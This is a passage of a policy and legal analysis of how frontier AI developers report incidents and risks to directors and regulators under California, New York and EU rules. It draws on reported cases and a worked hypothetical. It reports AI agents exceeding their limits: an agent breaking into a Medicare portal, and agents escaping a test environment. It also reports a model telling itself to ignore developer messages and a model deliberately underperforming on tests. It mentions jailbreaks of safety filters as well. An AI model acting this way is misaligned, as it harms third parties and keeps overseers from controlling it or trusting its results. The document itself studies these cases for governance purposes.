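| California | Incident with imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Discovering that risk |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Determining that it occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did |
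| New York | Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Identifying that risk |
| EU (Code) | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| EU (Code) | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | Same |
| EU (Code) | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU (Code) | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | Same |
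| EU (Code) | Incident still unresolved | At least every four weeks | Initial report |
| EU (Code) | Final report | 60 days | Resolution of the incident |

The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls New York's 72 hours a marked departure from California's 15 days. The difference in what starts the clock may matter as much. California's act doesn't define "discovering", so a developer could argue that it had discovered only something suspicious until it finished investigating. That argument is much harder to make in New York, where the 72 hours can run from facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, according to the final wording given in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*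 (2026). A company there can't sensibly gain time by delaying the meeting at which it would reach a conclusion.

In California, the developer must give the 24-hour notice to whichever authority is appropriate for the danger, such as the police or a public safety agency. That authority may not be the Office of Emergency Services. The act does not clearly excuse the developer from also reporting to the office within 15 days, so the developer should do both.

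A company can file its first incident report before it finishes investigating, whether it reports under California law, New York law or the Code. The first state report can be short. California requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the same four items for New York. Under the Code, a signatory that lacks some of the required information records the gap in its report.

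### When a federal report can replace a state report

California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's incident rules. The federal measure must have reporting standards that are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require any report to California.

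A developer that wants to use the alternative declares this to the Office. From then on, meeting the federal standard counts as meeting the state's, and failing to meet it violates state law. So if the Office designated a federal guidance document that was otherwise voluntary, it would become binding on any developer that chose it. The developer can withdraw its declaration, and the Office must cancel the designation if the federal standard stops qualifying.

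New York has a similar arrangement, but it saves developers less work. According to PolicyRisk, a developer that follows an approved federal standard must send the same reports to New York's office at the same time. The developer doesn't have to write a second report, and New York still receives the information. California might not receive it unless a federal agency passed the report on. Davis Polk notes that New York's office approves the federal laws or guidance that can serve as alternatives. Developers should plan to follow each state's own incident rules until that state has approved a federal standard.

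### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of old training and evaluation runs. The company emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September.

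The email, which described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing, went to an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff read it almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office did not hear about it for nine days. OpenAI prefers security inboxes of this kind under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws it finds in other organisations' software. They are a reasonable place to report a bug, but in this case OpenAI's own agent had already exploited the bug against a government.

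According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI explained that it had planned to finish investigating before it briefed any agency, and conceded that it ought to have passed on its early findings sooner. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for both the access and the response. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the lesson was "it is better to inform even with partial information", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email. Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately and then send regular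 updates. A witness from Anthropic said his company would have told the government within days.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and nobody was hurt, so the breach probably was not a critical safety incident under California law. New York's act was not yet in force. The Code's five-day rule might have applied if the intrusion was a serious cybersecurity breach and the Code covered unreleased models, but that report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels. None of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. A developer therefore needs its own rule for notifying whoever its model has harmed, and someone should call to check that the message reached a person who understands it.

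Much less is known about when OpenAI's leaders heard. Sam Altman, the chief executive, knew by 23 September at the latest, because Australia's prime minister had raised the breach with him directly by then (Zimmermann, 2026, *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals*). The date the directors learned of it does not appear to be public. If they heard in August, they had four weeks to ask why the Australian government had not been told, but if they heard in September, the company's internal reporting was as slow as its external reporting.

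OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California's act and the Code, describes how staff detect, rank and investigate incidents and then work out which authorities to tell. It doesn't name an officer who can send a notice or say when directors must hear of an incident. Under the framework, one OpenAI company answers to California and an Irish subsidiary answers to the EU. The subsidiary's own board oversees systemic risk for European purposes, so OpenAI may have to report an incident to two boards.

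### OpenAI's published cases

More is known about the leadership's part in an earlier case, in which OpenAI agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story, and that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites Reuters' report that the company's leadership had also known for weeks and kept the incident hidden while dealing with the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI says it regarded the incident as another example of misalignment, similar to others it had already shared, and a spokesperson denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

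OpenAI also said that nobody had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web points out that the company had signed the Code, which is such a standard, but concedes that a wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit cleanly into any of the Code's categories.

On 16 September, OpenAI published its own standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six cases. In one, a model left instructions in its own summaries to ignore messages from the developer. In others, models used the company's software repository as a message board or uploaded files to public websites without asking. Fried and Sabin (2026) describe the reporting procedure in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Any employee can flag a case. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, generally those involving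 third parties, take longer, though the company may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating.

This fills some of the gap around near misses, and no law required it. But cases with outside victims are on the slowest track, and early notice of them is optional. An overruled employee can appeal to senior leadership, which is little help if senior leadership made the decision. A right to take the case to a director would help more.

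### A suspected theft, day by day

Suppose that somebody may have stolen A-4's weights in June 2027, six weeks after Alder released the model. A full copy of the weights takes up 1,400 gigabytes (GB). This example assumes that New York defines an incident the same way California does.

| Date | What Alder learns | What directors get | What authorities get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 14 June | Overnight, 900 GB left a server that stores the weights. It may be a misdirected backup. | Three-sentence notice that evening | Nothing yet; Alder starts counting the Code's five days |
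| Tue 15 June | The receiving account is not Alder's. Someone used the login of a contractor who is on leave. | Update | Voluntary call to the FBI |
| Thu 17 June | A second transfer, of 500 GB, took place on 12 June. The total matches a full copy. | Correction | Nothing new |
| Fri 18 June | No new facts | Copy of the report | Initial report to the AI Office |
| Wed 23 June, 10:00 | An Ohio hospital is under cyberattack and a patient has been injured. The attackers' files name an unreleased build of A-4. | Emergency call | Police by 10:00 on 24 June; AI Office by 25 June; New York by 10:00 on 26 June; California by 8 July |
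| Thu 1 July | Investigators find that the attackers used another company's model. | Correction | Correction to each authority |
| Fri 16 July | The theft is still unresolved. | Copy of the report | Four-week update to the AI Office |

Alder would gain only one day by arguing that it has an unexplained transfer on Monday rather than a breach. The European report is due on Saturday 19 June if the count starts on Monday, and on Sunday if it starts on Tuesday, when theft becomes the likely explanation. Filing on Friday meets either deadline.

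Neither state requires a report that week, since the theft has injured nobody. Alder might still want to tell both states, if only so that officials don't learn of it from the press. California exempts reports of critical safety incidents from public records requests, but a voluntary letter about another kind of event may not be protected, so a phone call may be better.

The hospital's message immediately changes Alder's position, because the theft may now have caused an injury and the attack is still going on. Alder does not know that its model was involved, but the attackers' files mention a build that outsiders should never have seen, which is probably enough for a reasonable belief that it was. Alder should call the police and the hospital at once instead of spending the 24 hours debating the point. It should also tell the AI Office within two days, in case the damage to the hospital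 counts as serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's deadline is 8 July, but Alder has no good reason to delay sending the report there once New York has it.

A week later the link to A-4 turns out to be false. Alder was still right to send the notices of 23 to 26 June, provided that they described the link as suspected. California expressly allows amended reports. The theft itself remains a serious incident under the Code. The final report is due 60 days after the incident is resolved, but nobody can prove that a thief has deleted every copy. Alder should agree with the AI Office on what "resolved" means, perhaps that Alder has closed the route the thief used and finished its investigation. Otherwise it could be sending updates every four weeks for years.

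### One fact log for every notice

From the first alert on Monday, Alder keeps a single numbered log. Each entry records when something happened, when Alder learned of it, who established it and how, whether it is confirmed, suspected or disproved, and which notices have used it. The two times must stay separate because a regulator checking whether a report was late will want to know when Alder learned of the event. For example, the second transfer happened on 12 June, but Alder found it on 17 June.

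Nobody edits or deletes an entry. When the second transfer is discovered, it gets a new entry that refers back to the first, and the log immediately shows that Monday's notice to directors relied on the old figure and needs a correction. On 1 July, the same check produces a list of everyone who was told that A-4 might have been used against the hospital. Without that list, Alder could easily send a correction to New York and forget to send one to the police.

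Using the log also keeps inferences out of the notices. If management had told directors on Monday that no complete copy had left the company, because 900 GB is less than 1,400 GB, that would have been wrong by Thursday. The notice should give the measurement and state what is still unknown: "About 900 GB left a server that stores A-4's weights. We do not yet know what the files contained or who received them. The next update will come by 18:00 tomorrow." Directors and authorities can receive the same sentences, but directors will also need to know what management wants to do, for example whether to shut down other systems that the contractor's login could reach.

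Alder should keep the log on a separate system that only a few named people can open, because a thief still inside the network or a dishonest employee might otherwise read it.

### Who can send the notice

Directors should see periodic reports before the authorities do, but an incident notice has to go to the authorities first, because a board that meets in two weeks cannot approve a notice due in 24 hours. Alder's board should therefore pass a standing resolution that lets one officer notify any authority or affected organisation without anyone else's approval.

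The chief risk officer is a better choice to send the report than the head of security, who may have to report a failure in their own department. Two deputies should have the same power, so that someone is always reachable. In a group like OpenAI's, the officer needs this power from every company that owes a report. Lawyers have an hour to comment on a draft, but neither they nor the chief executive can block the report. All directors get the notice no later than the authority does.

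An officer with this much freedom will sometimes raise a false alarm, as Alder did over the hospital. A false alarm could frighten customers and take up the time of the European Commission's small evaluation unit. But it usually does less harm than silence, and a notice that separates confirmed facts from suspected ones is easy to correct. A mistaken decision not to notify is more dangerous, because nobody outside the company would see it. The chief risk officer should log each decision not to notify, with the reasons, and send it to the chair of the board the same day. If OpenAI had followed a rule like this, its chair would have known by mid-August that the company had found the Medicare breach and had not yet told Australia.

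## When directors and regulators are told different things

Incident notices can differ because engineers learn new facts between one notice and the next. Periodic reports come out more slowly, so they should match better, but they also differ, often for innocent reasons. A difference matters when it would lead directors and a regulator to different decisions about the same model.

### Harmless and harmful differences

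A board report with one paragraph on a security weakness and a Model Report with six pages on it can both be accurate. Two different failure rates can both be right if engineers repeated the test between reports. Accurate reports can also look contradictory because laws define risk differently. The hospital hacking test described earlier reveals a systemic risk under the EU's Code but no catastrophic risk under the state laws.

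Writers still have to explain differences between the two reports. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives results for a two-part filter used with a coding model released in February 2026. The first part catches more than 90% of material about cybersecurity. The second classifies that material by whether it is harmful or high-risk, and in a deliberately hard test it caught 77.8% of such prompts from users. If a board paper quoted only the 90% and a regulator's report only the 77.8%, both figures would be accurate, but the directors could easily believe that the filter stops nine in ten dangerous requests.

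The clearest harmful difference is a different conclusion, such as a risk rated "low" for the board and "very low" for the AI Office. Missing adverse evidence is harder to spot. In the same system card, OpenAI reports that its hired attackers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks (methods that get past a safeguard on every request in a test set) and found six. OpenAI concluded that bypassing this part of its defences takes a lot of effort. It also reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built a universal jailbreak in about ten hours, though the jailbreak needed repeated tries. A two-line summary for directors that kept only the 1,375 hours would be true but would leave out the best evidence against OpenAI's conclusion.

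A company can also leave a risky model out of scope. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety promises, describes a possible case at Google. In February 2026, Google released an upgraded Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a hard reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing risk evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests to Gallagher that Deep Think had been running on the newer model. If she is right, the published evaluations described a weaker model than the one people were using. Google's directors may have seen the further evaluations, so this is only a gap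 in what the public could read.

In the remaining harmful type, a report describes a safeguard as working when it is not. California accuses OpenAI of something close to this, and Anthropic has admitted a version of it.

### Which side hears less

Directors can know less than regulators, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank. This happens easily when compliance staff fill in the regulator's form while executives summarise the same evidence for the board. The regulator may then assume that the directors have accepted a risk they have never heard of, and so press the company less hard.

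Regulators can also know less than directors. Some omissions are legitimate, such as the commercial details in the board's supplement, but technical dissent should reach regulators too. Suppose Alder's head of testing tells the board that a filter probably fails twice as often as the official estimate, and the Model Report gives only the official estimate. The AI Office would then see less uncertainty than the directors do, and less than the evidence supports. Alder can leave out the objector's name, but it should include the higher estimate.

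The public is nearly always told the least. OpenAI's system card describes its account of the cyber safeguards as a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which contained details that could help attackers. That risk is a good reason to shorten the public version, but outsiders must then take OpenAI's word that the full report supports the same conclusion.

### What OpenAI's former directors said about their information

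OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. It said it had lost confidence in his leadership after a review found he had lacked candour with the board, according to Fortune (2024). The company decided to rehire him four days later.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who voted to remove Altman, gave evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). In May 2026, jurors watched part of McCauley's recorded testimony, in which she spoke of lies, resistance to oversight, and worries among senior leaders, and said the board had "real doubts" that it could trust what Altman told it (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT publicly. McCauley testified that directors had little confidence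 that the information they received let them make informed decisions.

OpenAI's answer rests mainly on an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of witnesses and read more than 30,000 documents. In the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that a breakdown in trust had led to Altman's dismissal, and that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". It also found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without letting him respond. It concluded that they were within their rights to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board expressed full confidence in him. OODA Loop (2024) reports that its chair, Bret Taylor, told reporters the review had found that the earlier board acted in good faith. Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation*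 (2024) reports that Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A director can lose trust in an executive's information without suspecting that any particular product is dangerous. But a director who has lost that trust cannot rely on the executive's safety reports either, so the finding that the dismissal wasn't about product safety is less reassuring than it sounds. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot tell which alleged omissions WilmerHale confirmed.

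The trial did not settle whether OpenAI had misinformed its board, because Musk's claim was that it had abandoned its charitable mission. The jury sided with OpenAI and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Musk's lawyer also contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, David Schizer, had to assume this was true, and his opinion was that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. The same test suits a false statement in a board report, because such a statement denies the directors the chance to decide, whether or not an accident follows.

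The episode is evidence of how much directors depend on management. But no law in 2023 required OpenAI to report these risks to an authority, so there is no disclosure to compare with what the directors heard.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing risk tiers

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its own risk policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out. Within days of the release, the Midas Project complained that OpenAI did not appear to have put in place the special safeguards against a misaligned model that this rating should have triggered (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). If the complaint is right, OpenAI may have violated California's SB 53.

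OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework requires those safeguards only when strong hacking skills come with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded in the system card that the wording was ambiguous and could suggest the safeguards applied regardless of autonomy, and it promised to clarify future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

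Even on OpenAI's reading, the answer depends on how autonomous the model was, and the company admitted that it had no robust test or threshold for autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The results in the system card are mixed. The model solved none of the multi-stage hacking scenarios set by Irregular, an outside security lab. But American government testers saw it reach novel results after tens of hours of analysis, and OpenAI wrote that its performance in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". This improvement does not show that the model had crossed a threshold, but it makes the lack of one harder to defend.

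OpenAI admitted in the system card that it checked the model's activity during internal use only afterwards, so this monitoring could not prevent harm in the way that a formal safeguards report on internal use would require. That admission should have interested directors more than the quarrel over wording. The public could read it on the day of the release, but nobody outside the company knows whether the board's Safety and Security Committee had read it by then. The case is a dispute about a public promise and does not show that directors and authorities were told different things.

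The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No authority appears to have announced a finding on the complaint since.

*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes further allegations that the Midas Project made in September. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI had promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers and used the older Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, does not assess loss of control. OpenAI responded that the older policy remains the foundation of its approach and that the newer one explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

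If OpenAI never assessed loss of control, directors and regulators were both missing an assessment that the company had promised. If it assigned the tiers but put them only in internal papers or in a confidential report to the AI Office, only the public is missing them. Forlini's account fits either case, and a director could find out which by asking to see the tiers.

Gallagher sees a similar weakness in Anthropic's use of two policies. She objects that the binding one, the Frontier Compliance Framework, defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. If directors judge a model by one policy and regulators by the other, both may get accurate answers, but to different questions.

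### California's allegations about OpenAI's safeguards

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, citing state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models in secure environments under constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later. It also said that it has improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

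If managers ignored the signs, they had information that contradicted the company's public assurances, and somebody should ask whether they told the directors. If they missed the signs, the directors and the public probably believed the same false assurances. The board papers from those weeks would help show which happened.

The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents, leaving the California Attorney General without most of the detail. As with the Medicare breach, nobody has made public what the directors knew or when.

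### Anthropic's corrections of its own errors

In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic published a list of four ways it had fallen short. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced the autonomy tests that the policy specified without amending the policy. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy described. The company judged that all four posed minimal risk. It then relaxed some of the requirements it had not met, such as extending the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests are worse.

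The missing elicitation techniques are the most relevant to whether directors and regulators are told different things, because Anthropic had already disclosed the omission in its internal Capability Report. People who read that report knew of a reason to doubt the scores before outsiders did, but Anthropic does not say whether its directors had read it.

Anthropic's policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 also contained ambiguous wording. Readers noticed that its phrase about doubling the rate of progress could mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic amended the policy on 2 April and logged the change. Correcting the policy itself is better than explaining the intended meaning in a system card, as OpenAI did, because the next reader of the policy sees the corrected text.

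The August 2026 Risk Report contains a more serious correction, about the bioweapon filters that were off for contractors. Directors also receive these reports, so in February they presumably read the same mistaken assessment as the public. Comparing the board's version with the public one would therefore not have revealed the mistake.

Self-reporting of this kind deserves some credit, since a company would look better if it hid its errors. But readers learn only about the errors a company has found and decided to publish.

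### A procedure for comparing the versions

A developer can look for divergence before each major filing with five steps.

1. List the material claims in every version, including reports already filed, slides for the board and public statements by executives. A claim is material if a different answer could change a director's vote or prompt a regulator to investigate.
2. Trace each claim to one original source, such as a test record or a system log, and note its date. Another report does not count as a source.
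3. Set the versions side by side and leave a visible blank where one of them omits the claim.
4. Classify each difference. If directors and regulators would decide the same way after swapping documents, the difference is probably harmless.
5. Correct every wrong version, and notify everyone who received it.

Any corrections must match the source material. Otherwise, a manager who learns that the board report is more pessimistic than the Model Report could remove the discrepancy by making the board report more optimistic. The checker should therefore report differences to the chief risk officer and the chair of the board's risk committee before anyone edits either report.

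Suppose Alder's internal auditor does this in mid-April 2027, shortly before the directors receive their papers for the release of A-4. She compares drafts of the board report, the Model Report and the transparency report with the internal-use summary that Alder sent to California and New York on 31 March. Here are five of the claims she checks.

| Claim | Versions | Source and date | Difference | Action |
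|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects planted misconduct | State summary: 92%. Board report and Model Report: 91% | Tests of 200 planted actions: 184 caught in January, 182 in April | Date; harmless | Add the test date to each figure |
| A-4 could help with cyberattacks | Board report: serious risk. Transparency report: no catastrophic risk | February test in which a person directed every attack | Legal definition; harmless once explained | State the definition and the test's main result in both |
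| Residual risk of sabotage | Board report: low. Model Report: very low | Verdict signed by the chief risk officer on 9 April: low | Different conclusion; harmful | Correct the Model Report before filing; tell directors; find out who changed the word |
| The misuse filter resists outside attackers | Model Report: one tester got past it in six hours. Board report: "300 hours of outside testing" | Tester's report, 26 March | Missing adverse evidence; harmful | Add the result to the board report and put it on the agenda |
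| Contractors lose access when their projects end | All versions: Alder repaired the automatic process on 12 March | System log, 14 April: the process is still in trial mode and has removed nobody | No difference, but a safeguard is not working; harmful | Remove the access that day; correct every draft; notify directors and both states |

The difference between the detection figures is harmless because both are above 90%, and Alder's judgement about sabotage would stop holding only if detection fell to that level. If the April test had caught 178 planted actions, or 89%, the states would still be relying on an old figure that supported a conclusion Alder could no longer defend. The auditor would then have to treat the difference as harmful, and Alder would have to send the states an update.

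Alder's directors heard less than a regulator about the six-hour result. This may not have been intentional. The person who cut the board report to ten pages may have thought that a single successful attack was a technical detail and that the total of 300 hours was a fair summary.

Comparing the four documents would not have exposed the error in the claim about contractors, because all four agreed. The auditor found it by opening the log. This step takes the most time, so a team in a hurry will be tempted to check claims against the base report instead.

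### Who can make the comparison

Internal auditors are best placed to do all five steps, since the board can give them access to its papers, the filings and the underlying records. They may lack the expertise to judge a model's test results, so they should be able to get help from an engineer who did not work on the report. Because they are also employees, they should be able to take a finding straight to a director.

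External reviewers are more independent but usually see less. A reviewer who has a complete risk report can compare it with the public version, but needs the board's papers to know what the directors were told. Some outsiders can also test a claim on the model itself. For example, the UK institute jailbroke OpenAI's filter in ten hours, which showed a weakness that comparing documents could not have revealed.

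Staff often notice an error first. The engineer who ran a test may recognise a wrong figure if she has seen the version that contains it, but she may not know whether the discrepancy is serious enough for a formal complaint. Employees with such doubts can make informal inquiries under Anthropic's rules on reporting noncompliance, which since early 2026 have allowed them for possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline in March 2024 that contractors can use too, unlike the channel that SB 53 requires. Directors receive reports from SB 53's channel every quarter, so a discrepancy reported there may reach the board without passing through the people who wrote the two versions.

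Among outsiders, the AI Office has the best chance of comparing what directors and regulators were told. It already holds the Model Report, and under Measure 10.1 of the Code it can request records of key decisions, perhaps including the board's papers. But it has to think to ask, and its evaluation unit is small, so it will probably ask only after an incident or a tip, long after the release. A developer that keeps the auditor's table can answer such a request in a day.

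The state offices that receive internal-use summaries have no comparable right to see board papers. California's attorney general can issue subpoenas, and served one on OpenAI in an inquiry into the cybersecurity risks of its models, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. The state now complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. A state with subpoena power can therefore still wait months for documents worth comparing.

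All of these people work mainly from written records, but McCauley's testimony was about what a chief executive told directors, much of which would have been in conversation. The board secretary should record any spoken statement about a model's risks that goes beyond the written report, so that an auditor can check it later.

### When every version is wrong

Agreement between the versions is weak evidence that they are true. Suppose five teams measured a risk independently and each had a 10% chance of getting it wrong. The chance that all five were wrong would be one in 100,000 (0.1⁵). If one team measured it and the other four copied the result, the chance would be 10%. Linked versions are copied to prevent contradictions, but copying also removes a warning sign. Two teams that measured the risk separately and disagreed would know that something needed explaining.

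The Hugging Face attack probably began with an error of this kind. In an August 2026 letter to OpenAI about the attack, a group of state attorneys general said the company had not checked whether its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). If OpenAI's staff believed it was, every report based on their account would have repeated the mistake, and an auditor who compared those reports would have found them consistent.

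Commercial pressure can also distort a judgement before anyone writes it down. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it created an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, since a different finding could have forced the company to slow down. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But if a team does favour the convenient answer, the board, the AI Office and the public will all receive the same biased judgement.

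The model may be the source of the error. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues warn that internal models often have access to the systems that evaluate them, and that a misaligned model might interfere with its own tests or deliberately underperform. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, found that the model sometimes underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology, and in some cases reasoned explicitly about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. In the test record, a score lowered this way looks the same as a genuine one, so even an auditor who traces the claim to its source will not catch it.

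Finding errors that both reports share requires testing the safeguards themselves. Each quarter, Alder's auditor could pick two or three safeguards on which the main conclusion depends and ask people who did not build them to test them. They might send a banned request to see whether the filter is on, try a dummy contractor account after its project has ended, or attempt to reach the internet from the isolated test environment. The teams that run the safeguards should get no warning, and the directors should get the results even when nothing fails.

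## Legal consequences of inconsistent reports

Suppose Alder's auditor had missed the changed word in April, and Alder had told its directors that the risk of sabotage was "low" but told the AI Office that it was "very low". If A-4 then damaged another company's systems in the autumn and investigators asked for Alder's papers, the board report would be evidence that the Model Report understated the risk. Alder could hardly dismiss the board report as an outsider's opinion, since its own management wrote it for directors who needed the truth.

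American courts often exclude second-hand statements, but they generally let one side use the other's earlier statements against it. A board report can help an opponent show that a disclosure was wrong, that the company knew it was wrong, and that management thought the matter important enough to put before directors. But a board paper dated 20 April can't prove what the company knew on 1 April, which is another reason to date every figure.

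Giving directors and the regulator the same report can also help the company. If the report's conclusion is wrong, the mistake looks honest because directors read the same conclusion, backed by the same evidence, as the regulator did.

### False statements under the state laws

SB 53, in the text on Public.Law, bars any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also bars large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they are following their own frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believed that a filter was on without asking anyone to check acted in good faith, but perhaps not reasonably.

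A board report that contradicts the public report can defeat this defence. If Alder's directors read in April that a third of the monitoring alarms go unread, and its transparency report in May says that staff review them all, Alder can hardly argue that it believed the public statement. If both documents had contained the error, the dispute would be about whether Alder should have checked the claim.

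The bans do not specify an audience, so read literally, they could cover a false statement that management makes to the company's directors. A court might doubt that the legislature meant "statement" to include what a company tells its own board, and no court appears to have ruled on this.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller developers are also subject to the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they face no penalty under this section for breaking it. The analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments to the bill that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exception.

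At least one developer, Anthropic, has argued that the law should explicitly forbid a lab from lying about whether it complies with its framework.

In New York, the maximum penalty under the RAISE Act is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Private individuals can't sue under the act, according to the alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. After notice and a hearing, the new office can itself fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement or correct false information.

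These caps do not limit what a state can claim under other laws. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the state's unfair competition law, which caps penalties at only $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. A false safety claim on a page that millions of customers read could in theory cost a developer far more under the unfair competition law than under SB 53.

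### Fines in the EU

Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage cap applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so an honest mistake can lead to a fine if the provider was careless. In practice, this may not differ much from California's test, under which a careless developer can also be penalized.

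One ground for a fine is supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to a formal request. If the AI Office asks for all assessments of A-4's sabotage risk and Alder sends the Model Report but not the more pessimistic board paper, the reply could break this rule by being incomplete, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

This ground applies less clearly to a Model Report that a signatory submits under the Code without a formal request. If the report were misleading, the Commission might instead argue that the provider had failed in its duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, which is a separate ground with the same maximum fine. When setting the fine, the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, and take account of commitments the provider made under the Code.

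The maximum penalties differ widely. The table assumes that Alder had a turnover of $2 billion last year and that each state counts five false statements as five violations.

| Case | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false statement | $1 million | $1 million | $60 million |
| Five false statements | $5 million | $13 million | $60 million, if the Commission imposes a single fine |
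| One false statement, if turnover were $20 billion | $1 million | $1 million | $600 million |

With a turnover of $2 billion, Alder takes in $1 million in under four and a half hours. A state penalty of that size would do little to deter it, although the publicity might. All three authorities could also act on the same false statement.

### SolarWinds

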